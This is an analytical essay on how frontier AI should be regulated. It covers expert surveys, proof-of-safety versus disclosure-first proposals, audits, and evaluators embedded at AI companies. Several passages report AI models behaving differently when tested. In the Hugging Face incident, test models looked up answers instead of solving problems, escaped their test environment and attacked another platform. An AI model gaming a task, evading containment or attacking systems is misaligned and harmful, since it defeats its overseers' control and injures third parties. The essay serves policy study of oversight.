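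Respondents were more guarded in their written comments, which ran to about 120 pages, than in their ratings. Many compared incident reporting to the successful systems in aviation, but one warned that regulators could be overwhelmed by reports. Others wrote that auditors lack standard methods and must be independent, and that a company assessing its own model has an interest in releasing it.

People in industry made up 17% of those invited to the survey by Uuk and colleagues but only 8% of respondents, or about six replies from 52 people. Academics and non-profit staff replied at more than twice that rate. Three of the survey's organisers work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. Uuk and colleagues took many of their measures from the 2023 survey, which shares an author with theirs, so the two surveys' similar results are only partly independent.

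### Thresholds that a government could enforce

The survey that came closest to asking about law was *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 (44%) took part. About 70% of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The rest were AI researchers active in research and policy discussions. All 98 statements were optional, and the number of people answering fell from about 160 at the start to about 113 by the end.

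On the same scale from −2 to 2, respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (1.56). They also agreed that government authorities should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46). They firmly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

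The score of 1.46 for "enforceable" is not clear evidence of strong support for binding rules, because the word has two possible meanings, as Schuett, Choi and colleagues note. Some respondents may have been calling for a law, while others may have meant only that a threshold should be clear enough for an authority to apply. Someone who opposes speed limits could still agree that "thirty miles an hour" is enforceable in the second sense, unlike "a sensible speed".

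Respondents were less united about what should happen when a system crosses a threshold. They thought a company whose system crosses a red line should notify the government (1.26) and pause development and deployment (1.27). They agreed less strongly that a company whose system crosses a capability threshold should prepare a safety case (0.97) and should pause if it lacks adequate safeguards (0.83).

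The survey also covered risk thresholds, which set a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Respondents liked the idea of enforceable limits, but their average answer was exactly zero, or neutral, on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule such as a ban on deployment. The organisers attribute this mainly to the unreliability of current methods for estimating risk. The result makes the survey harder to cite in favour of requiring proof of safety.

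Respondents were more divided over training compute than any other subject. Their answers on whether some thresholds should use it averaged 0.28 and had the widest spread in the survey. Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of a compute threshold. Respondents widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable (1.20), and they moderately supported using it to select systems for closer examination (0.68).

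The organisers never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable. Four respondents objected that the fixed answer choices gave them little room to reject the survey's assumptions.

In a separate public consultation, 45 participants could answer in their own words. When asked what should happen to systems that exceed a threshold, 13 mentioned accountability and liability. None of the four surveys included a statement about fining companies or making them pay for harm, so they measured expert agreement on audits but not on penalties.

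### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran its survey from April to June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, 237 of them covering every section. CFR recruited respondents from its own members and from a network of foreign policy institutes, and the published results give no response rate. Of those who gave personal details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were at least 65. Only 39% rated their familiarity with technical developments in AI as four or five out of five.

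More than 80% of respondents expected international AI governance in 2035 to be more fragmented than coherent. Only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep pace with AI. Respondents most often chose a deal between the United States and China as the most likely driver of any binding multilateral agreement.

CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asks respondents to forecast how likely it is that a binding treaty on frontier AI, with verification or enforcement, will be in force by 2035. The answers are useful for assessing whether international enforcement is realistic, but they do not measure support for it, since a respondent who answers "very unlikely" may still want the treaty very much.

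More than 70% of respondents thought that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and a similar share thought a binding treaty would. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal interpret the accident result as showing that an accident is "the most likely trigger for change". This reads too much into the result, because respondents rated what an accident would do if it happened and were not asked which trigger was most likely.

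For comparison, Brandt and Segal cite a March 2026 survey in which 74% of Americans considered government regulation of AI inadequate. The expert surveys have no such direct question about regulation. But this question is so broad that someone worried about fake videos and someone who wants to license frontier models could both say that the government is doing too little.

| Survey | Replies | What respondents judged | Did it ask what the law should require? |
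|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023 | 51 of 92 (55%) | What AGI labs should do | No |
| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | 76 of 303 (25%) | How well measures would work | No: respondents assumed a legal requirement |
| Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025 | 166 of 379 (44%) | How to set and use thresholds | Partly: "enforceable" thresholds, and who should set them |
| Brandt and Segal, 2026 | 362, from an unstated number | What will happen by 2035 | No |

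### Do other researchers answer differently?

About 62% of respondents to the survey by Uuk and colleagues worked outside AI safety, in fields such as critical infrastructure, discrimination and biological or nuclear risks. But respondents overall favoured much the same measures as those in the 2023 survey, including audits and risk assessments before deployment. This suggests that support for those measures extends beyond people who worry about AGI. However, the respondents from other fields also study how AI can cause harm, so they are not representative of AI researchers in general.

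Employees of private companies seem to differ from other respondents, mainly over the role of government. In the thresholds survey, they leaned slightly against using compute to identify systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). They also showed less support for requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a system exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). The private-sector averages that Schuett, Choi and colleagues report are all multiples of one-twelfth, so they may be based on as few as twelve people.

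The 2023 survey results suggest a similar pattern. On average, lab employees gave lower scores than academics to notifying a state actor before deployment (0.55 against 1.45), registering large training runs (0.87 against 1.64) and pausing when dangerous capabilities appear (1.36 against 1.91). With only 25 lab employees and about a dozen academics, none of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant. Still, it is plausible that people at AI companies like safety practices more than reporting to the government.

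Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported that lab employees agreed with the statements more than academics did overall, but this difference deserves less weight because it does not fit the paper's own table of scores for each statement. They gave overall scores of 1.54 for lab employees and 1.16 for academics, and suggested that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. A simple average of the 50 scores in the table gives 1.42 for lab employees and 1.45 for academics.

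None of the four surveys took a random sample of AI researchers. Someone who builds medical imaging software and rarely thinks about catastrophic risk had little chance of being invited to any of them. A better survey could draw a thousand names at random from researchers who publish at large machine learning conferences and ask whether the law should require, for example, a regulator's approval before release. It should also follow up with some of those who did not reply, to see whether their views differ.

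### The Delphi method

A better sample would not fix vague statements. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, deals with this problem by running a survey in several rounds. Panel members first answer privately and give their reasons. The organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the scores and arguments. Members can change their answers, or keep them and explain why. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing or agreement reaches a level fixed in advance, such as 75%.

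Suppose 80% of the panel agrees in the first round that developers should have to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. The comments might show that half of those who agreed had a published report in mind, while the other half wanted a regulator to approve the release. For the second round, the organiser would split the statement in two and add details, such as which models it covers and what happens if the tests are inconclusive. Agreement might then be 90% for requiring a report and 45% for requiring approval. These two figures would be much more useful to a legislator than the original 80%.

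Respondents' reasons matter as much as their scores. Some of the 55% who do not support approval might think the tests are too unreliable, so better tests could change their minds. Better tests would not sway others, who might think no government should have the power to block a model.

Anonymity also helps on a Delphi panel, because a junior researcher who might hesitate to contradict a Turing Award winner at a meeting does not know whose argument they are rejecting. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues held a one-hour workshop alongside their survey, with 21 of the people they had invited. Participants discussed obstacles such as competition between labs and the lack of agreed criteria for audits, and some suggested binding regulation as a way to put pressure on companies. The workshop was a single live discussion, without repeated rounds of anonymous scoring.

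The method does not correct for how panel members are selected, and a panel of people who signed the Beijing statement would probably agree quickly. Organisers would have to recruit opponents of licensing and keep them until the end. Panels can also appear to converge because members get tired of defending an unpopular answer, or because dissenters drop out between rounds. Organisers should therefore publish how many members dropped out and what they had answered in earlier rounds.

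## The view that developers must show safety before they proceed

Many of the researchers who signed the joint statements think the law should keep a frontier model off the market until its developer has shown that it is safe. In a statement to US senators, Russell wrote that developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. Bengio and colleagues likewise refuse to treat the coming frontier systems as "safe unless proven unsafe". Supporters of this view argue that developers know more about their systems than regulators do, that a system may be dangerous even if tests reveal no danger, and that a catastrophe would do far more harm than a delay.

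### What developers know and what tests can show

A developer has the training data, the records of failed experiments, the versions of the model without safeguards and the engineers who built it. A regulator starts with what the company hands over and usually has far less money. In May 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, the government body responsible for testing models, had an annual budget of $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the FDA, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*.

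When the regulator has to prove danger, a company can make that harder by withholding facts. Requiring the company to prove safety gives it a reason to disclose evidence, because withholding it delays the company's own product. *Certified Safe* recommends approval requirements partly because they promote transparency.

This is a good argument for making developers produce the evidence. It doesn't settle whether a release should go ahead when the evidence is inconclusive, since a law could compel companies to disclose everything and still let them release a model unless the regulator proves it dangerous. To argue that inconclusive evidence should block a release, supporters rely on the limits of testing.

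Testers who get a model to write working malware know it can, but if they fail, the model may lack the ability or they may have asked in the wrong way. Bengio and colleagues warn that a capability that doesn't show up in tests may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training, and that advanced systems might behave differently when someone is evaluating them. The IDAIS participants in Venice thought testing too coarse to guarantee the safety of advanced systems (Gardels, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). A safe model and a dangerous one can therefore produce the same clean result, and whether development then proceeds depends on who bears the burden of proof.

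In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) accuses AI companies of reversing the burden of proof. Under their voluntary policies, a company keeps building larger models until an evaluation finds a dangerous capability, so it can continue if the evaluation misses one. *Affirmative safety* draws a similar lesson from the physicist Richard Feynman's analysis of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Seals had eroded on earlier flights without destroying a shuttle. Feynman considered this a warning because nobody understood the erosion well enough to say it would stay harmless.

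### What a wrong decision costs

Bengio and colleagues write that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". But a government can prepare without delaying any product, so a rule that holds models back needs a further argument. It has to show that the expected loss from proceeding without proof of safety is greater than the expected loss from delay, where expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

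Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. Releasing it now has an expected loss of $100 billion. Six more months of safety work would halve the chance, which lowers the expected loss to $50 billion, but people would go without $20 billion of benefits in the meantime. Waiting is the better choice because it costs $70 billion in total, $30 billion less than releasing now. The other rows of the table each change one assumption. All the numbers are invented.

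| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe, now → after waiting | Benefits lost by waiting | Expected loss if released now | Expected loss if delayed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% → 0.5% | $20 billion | $100 billion | $70 billion | Wait |
| Catastrophe is less likely | 0.1% → 0.05% | $20 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion | Release |
| Benefits are more valuable | 1% → 0.5% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion | Release |
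| Waiting doesn't improve safety | 1% → 1% | $20 billion | $100 billion | $120 billion | Release |

Waiting is better when the harm from a catastrophe, multiplied by how much waiting reduces its probability, is greater than the benefits lost. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't justify a delay by itself. In the second row, the catastrophe is still 500 times as bad as the delay, but waiting lowers its probability by only 1 in 2,000, so release is better.

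If the other numbers in the starting case stay the same, waiting and proceeding are equally good when the initial chance of catastrophe is 0.4%. Nobody can measure such a probability precisely, but someone who thinks 1% and 0.1% equally likely should use the average, 0.55%, and wait, because that is above 0.4%. I think this is the best version of the cost argument. A person can doubt that a catastrophe is likely and still favour delay, because the higher estimate accounts for most of the average.

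Some supporters believe much more could be lost. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They note that the nuclear industry and other industries take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

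In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), who has warned about AI risk for many years, considers the case where the benefits are enormous too. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by ending ageing. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* must be below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the threshold is about 33%.

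One calculation in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares launching immediately with never launching, and counts only people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting for safety research, the best delay is usually between zero and nine years, and longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom declined to endorse counting only existing people as the right view overall. The paper is therefore a serious argument against an indefinite ban, but a much weaker one against requiring a developer to spend an extra year on safety.

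Researchers also disagree about when a delay does the most good. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of very rapid progress and finds that earlier pauses are worth more. In its model, a month's pause at the start multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1.12, or by about 1.29 if the developer moves its research computing power to safety. After roughly 16 months, pausing makes things worse, because the existing AI model is already dangerous and there is little future risk left for research to prevent. The result could reverse if stronger AI models make safety research much more productive. A legislator who accepts the 2026 paper's result would want approval before training, while Bostrom's plan fits approval before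 release.

### From a safety case to a prohibition

Under the mildest proposals, developers would write a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It considers safety cases for companies' own decisions as well as for regulators. A safety case shifts the legal burden of proof only when a regulator can reject it, so one that a company writes for itself does not.

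To judge whether a system is safe enough, the regulator needs a limit on risk. Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. *Affirmative safety* gives illustrative limits: 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. It doesn't specify a time period for these limits, which affects how much total risk they allow. If the first limit applied separately to each model, and companies released 20 such models a year for ten years, the total risk could reach about 1 in 500.

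Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get permission before they deploy or develop a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) compares deployment licences, which resemble those in other high-risk industries, with development licences. It concludes that deployment licences may not be enough on their own, because a model could be stolen or used internally before release. A development licence could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

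The Future of Life Institute now wants both kinds. Its president, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, made four demands of every country on 24 September 2026:

- licensing that forces companies to guarantee that their systems are controllable and safe, before development and again before release
- liability for AI companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm
- a halt to developing the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
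- exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements

A "guarantee" is a much stricter standard than keeping risk below a limit. An aircraft maker can show that crashes will be extremely rare, but cannot guarantee there will be none. The third demand also goes beyond licensing, because a company could not get permission for that work however good its application was.

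The Future of Life Institute had already asked for a prohibition on superintelligence, which *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Under the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the prohibition could end only once most scientists agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and only with "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025. The statement has 71,390 signatures, including those of Bengio, Hinton and Russell and 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

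The second condition, public buy-in, is separate from proof of safety. Even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, the prohibition would remain until the public wanted it built. The institute's poll, which Hardin reports, found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The statement does not explain how anyone would measure consensus or buy-in, or which countries' publics would count.

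The statement also doesn't identify which research to stop. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, interprets it as opposing any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. Under that interpretation, companies could keep improving ordinary models until they got close to superintelligence, but someone would have to be able to tell when they were close.

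Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a detailed international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about four times that limit. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, and might last for decades. They acknowledge that it would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities, creating some risk of authoritarian abuse and ending the American lead.

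Support for prohibition continued after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. That September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning.

### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Supporters often point out that other industries already have to show safety first. A drug company studies dosing and toxicity, then runs several phases of clinical trials that can involve thousands of patients. *Certified Safe* reports that FDA experts have six to ten months to decide on the application and can investigate the company's claims during that time.

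A drug is a fixed compound with a stated use and dose, and doctors can count side effects among the patients who take it. A general-purpose model has many uses, and its developer keeps changing it. The worst harms might also fall on people who never used it. Even if a trial with 5,000 ordinary users found no problems, it might not show whether the model would help the rare user who wants to make a pathogen.

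For a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer and the US Federal Aviation Administration agree on a series of tests. The manufacturer loads prototypes heavily on the ground, exposes them to extreme conditions and flies them in many kinds of weather. The agency approves the design only after checking that the results meet its rules. The comparison with AI is weak because aircraft engineers understand why a wing breaks and can calculate the load that will break it. Unlike a wing, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

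*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The numerical limits also come from nuclear power. According to *Affirmative safety*, a US reactor design must be expected to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The risk of death from reactor accidents must also stay below 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face, which is much lower than a 0.1% chance of dying. Engineers can estimate the chance of core damage by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of an AI model.

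Bengio and colleagues recognise that AI is unusual because it can act autonomously, improve very quickly and behave adversarially, and because the damage may be irreversible. These differences strengthen the case for caution, but they also make the older industries' methods harder to apply to AI. The precedents show that modern economies can function under a rule that requires makers to show their products are safe, but not that an AI company could satisfy such a rule.

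### A standard nobody can meet

Critics object that requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban. Some supporters of the requirement have made statements that back this objection. Miotti, for example, wrote in 2023 that experts did not know how to control AGI and that the necessary safeguards did not exist.

Bengio and colleagues reply that showing a system is safe is easier when its capabilities are limited. A developer might only need to show that a weak model cannot do much damage, so the requirement would become demanding only as models became dangerous. Russell says the superintelligence statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures.

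*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the project's technical teams make a safety case to its board at each of a series of thresholds. It acknowledges that the teams may be unable to make a watertight case for a very advanced model before training it, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

This reply seems more honest to me. If nobody can yet meet the standard for the most advanced systems, the rule is a moratorium of unknown length on those systems, and Russell's distinction will matter little to a company that has to stop. The rule could also ban today's models, depending on the limits a regulator sets and how much evidence current methods can provide, which is discussed under "Can a developer show that a system is safe?"

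### The advantage to large companies

Approval costs money, and a large company can spread the cost over far more customers than a small one can. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early-warning system for AI risk, acknowledges that its plan could burden small and open-source developers and that established companies could capture the regulator. Its remedies include lighter duties for less important developers and cooling-off periods to slow the movement of staff between regulator and industry. *Certified Safe* lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among the public supporters of approval regulation. A sceptic could read their support as a sign that such regulation would suit their companies.

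Russell called the complaint that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous", and said in 2024 that sandwich shops faced more rules than AI companies. The comparison may show that AI had too few rules, but it does not show that a licence would treat small companies fairly.

*Certified Safe* gives a better answer, that only a few companies would need approval because training a dangerous model costs so much. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would not be training one. This argument works only if the threshold is high, such as 10^26 operations. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires approval from 10^22, which a single chip performing 10^15 operations a second could reach in about four months, so the rule would cover many university groups.

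### Use and testing before release

A third objection is that a duty to prove safety before release comes too late. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, observe that the models behind the summer's incidents had not been released. In one case, models that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems looked for answers online instead of solving the problems, escaped from an inadequate test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A licence for public release would not yet have applied to them.

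Existing and proposed laws have similar gaps. Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those it builds solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls this an open question. Kwon and Casper contrast these gaps with the oversight of nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and drug trials, where the regulator sees the plan before testing begins. They add that a company can change an internal system continuously, so it may not be obvious when to demand a new safety case.

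Supporters of development licences can reasonably take this objection as an argument for their version. But requiring permission to train a model would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face unless the permission came with rules on how to contain and monitor the model during tests. The incident also shows that trying to prove a model is safe can itself cause harm, because the developer has to test the model's most dangerous abilities. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for such research, and warn that a sufficiently powerful model might escape from even the best test environment.

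## The view that disclosure and outside audit should come first

A regulator can't reject a safety case until someone has decided what a good one contains, and many researchers doubt that governments know enough to do this yet. They would start with rules that help regulators learn. Companies would have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, the law would protect employees who raise concerns, and outsiders would test the models and check the companies' claims. Stricter rules could follow once regulators knew what to require.

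### The California Report

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety, and asked three academic and think-tank leaders for advice on what to do instead. The answer came in June 2025 from Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, who summarise their approach as "trust but verify". They take no position on any particular bill. Their eight principles are roughly these:

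1. Target rules carefully, weighing benefits against material risks.
2. Use many kinds of evidence, including simulations and history as well as observed harm.
3. Take early choices seriously, because they are hard to reverse.
4. Make companies publish information, and have independent experts check it.
5. Use greater transparency to improve accountability, competition and public trust.
6. Protect whistleblowers, and give legal protection to outsiders who test models.
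7. Collect reports of harm after release.
8. Choose thresholds that suit the purpose of each rule.

Half of the list is about getting information, and none of it requires a developer to show that a model is safe before release. Someone can want disclosure now and safety cases later, and the people involved in the two approaches overlap. Bengio and Hadfield, who signed most of the joint statements, gave feedback on the draft, and Dawn Song, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, was a senior adviser.

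The argument for waiting is that the science is still unsettled. Bommasani and colleagues describe current evaluation methods as "nascent and ad hoc", with no common standard for measuring how much a model adds to what a person can do. Experts looking at the same evidence disagree about whether the most severe risks are decades or a few months away.

A disclosure law still has to specify who must disclose. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and would choose them based on the rule's purpose. They mention training compute and number of users as possible measures. Compute might suit a duty to test a model before release, when it has no users yet. The number of users might work better for a duty to report accidents, because a weaker model with 100 million users can cause more accidents than a stronger one with a thousand.

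They want a way to replace the measure itself as well as update the number. By their account, developers were getting better results by letting models do more computation while answering, which training compute does not count, and DeepSeek's R1 model showed that a given level of performance was getting cheaper to reach. A threshold in the wrong place does less damage under a disclosure law than under a licensing law, because a company covered by mistake has to publish some documents rather than wait for permission.

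### The evidence dilemma

Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments can get evidence sooner by passing rules meant mainly to produce it. This is their answer to the evidence dilemma, in which a government must either act on weak evidence or risk acting too late. The dilemma rests on the assumption that governments can't change when evidence becomes available.

Such rules also need less evidence to justify them. Banning a model is hard to defend without good reason to think it dangerous, but a reasonable suspicion that accidents will happen is enough to justify a duty to report them. With reporting, the government finds out earlier if AI is unsafe, at the risk of some unnecessary paperwork if it turns out to be safe.

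The other part of their answer is to accept more kinds of evidence. They would let legislators rely on simulations, attempts to make models misbehave, and the kind of reasoning that lets people predict a nuclear weapon's enormous damage without watching one explode. They balance this by asking how much a model adds to existing risks. It adds little, for example, if a search engine already gives a would-be poisoner the same help.

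Their own report is a small example of how disclosure can work. Between the March 2025 draft and the final version in June, they found that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Both facts came from documents that the companies chose to publish, and another company could have withheld such results.

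The weak point of starting with disclosure is timing. If companies' reports reveal a serious danger after one year and the legislature then takes two years to pass a law, nobody is protected for three years, which is several generations of models. The automatic triggers that Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Science* would remove most of the second delay, but somebody would have to choose them now, using today's weak evidence. Disclosure first therefore works well for dangers that grow gradually and give warnings, but poorly for one whose first clear sign is a catastrophe.

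### Tobacco, oil and the internet

Bommasani and colleagues support their principles with three histories, one of them about tobacco. In the 1950s, researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies confirmed this in their own studies but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first American regulation, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

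Oil companies did something similar. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and possible melting of the ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. According to the paper, independent assessment of the companies' research could have helped governments act earlier. The paper states that it is not accusing AI companies of having the same motives.

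In both cases, though, independent scientists had already published much of what the companies knew. Turning that knowledge into law still took decades, so these histories give only modest support to the hope that disclosure leads to regulation. They give stronger support to compulsory access for outsiders, because nobody outside an AI company can study an unreleased model without the company's permission, whereas epidemiologists could study smokers without asking a tobacco company.

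The third history is about the internet. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that was supposed to count the machines online. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had been warning about weak security since the 1970s, but policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time. By the time the internet became commercial, its insecure design was very hard to change.

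This argument supports building in safety early, which takes more than disclosure, so a supporter of safety cases could use it too. The shorter success stories in the California Report, on pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, also involve requirements for the product itself. However, early laws can be as hard to change as early designs, so a legislature that wrote today's unreliable tests into law might be stuck with them.

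### What an audit would examine

The tobacco case also shows that a company can publish misleading information, so somebody has to check it. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues described how this could work. They argue that publication can never be enough, because some safety details should stay secret and many take an expert to interpret. A full description of a model's filters, for example, would help people get around them. An auditor could read the description in private and publish a conclusion about whether the filters work.

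The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the AI system
- theft of models or user data, and tampering
- social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

For each, auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, because even a well-behaved model is dangerous if a thief can copy it or managers ignore test results. They would need access to the models' internal workings, training records, figures on how the company divides its computing power, and minutes of decisions, as well as interviews with staff.

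Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader should place in an audit. At level 1, the highest anyone had reached when they wrote, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At level 2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine its risks more broadly. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even a good audit today depends on the company being fairly honest.

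An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. In this proposal, each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when they change. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring, and reassess after a major release or a serious incident.

An auditor who depends on fees from the company being audited may hesitate to upset it. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient firm, and require a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. They would create a body to supervise auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for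 METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess frontier models. These organisations would gain from a bigger market for audits, but they also have more experience of such work than almost anyone else.

Auditors can depend on AI companies even when the companies don't pay them. Donors fund METR, but AI companies give it access to models and free usage. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment, and each could withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its information. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the pilot's design and made it slower to challenge redactions. A legal right of access would probably make auditors more independent than any change in who pays them.

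### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. After the attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies.

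Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories. The company compares the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, though examiners work for a regulator and banks have to let them in, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

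In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI progress could itself be dangerous, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. METR did have the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

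OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce is reviewing the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and for delays in publication.

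The detailed terms vary. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and further terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
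| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests |
| What the company can keep out of public reports | Information in predefined sensitive categories | Confidential information, and anything learned from employees that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
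| What the evaluator can disclose anyway | Whether redactions occurred and affected its findings | How redactions and refusals to confirm limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how the limits affected its conclusions |

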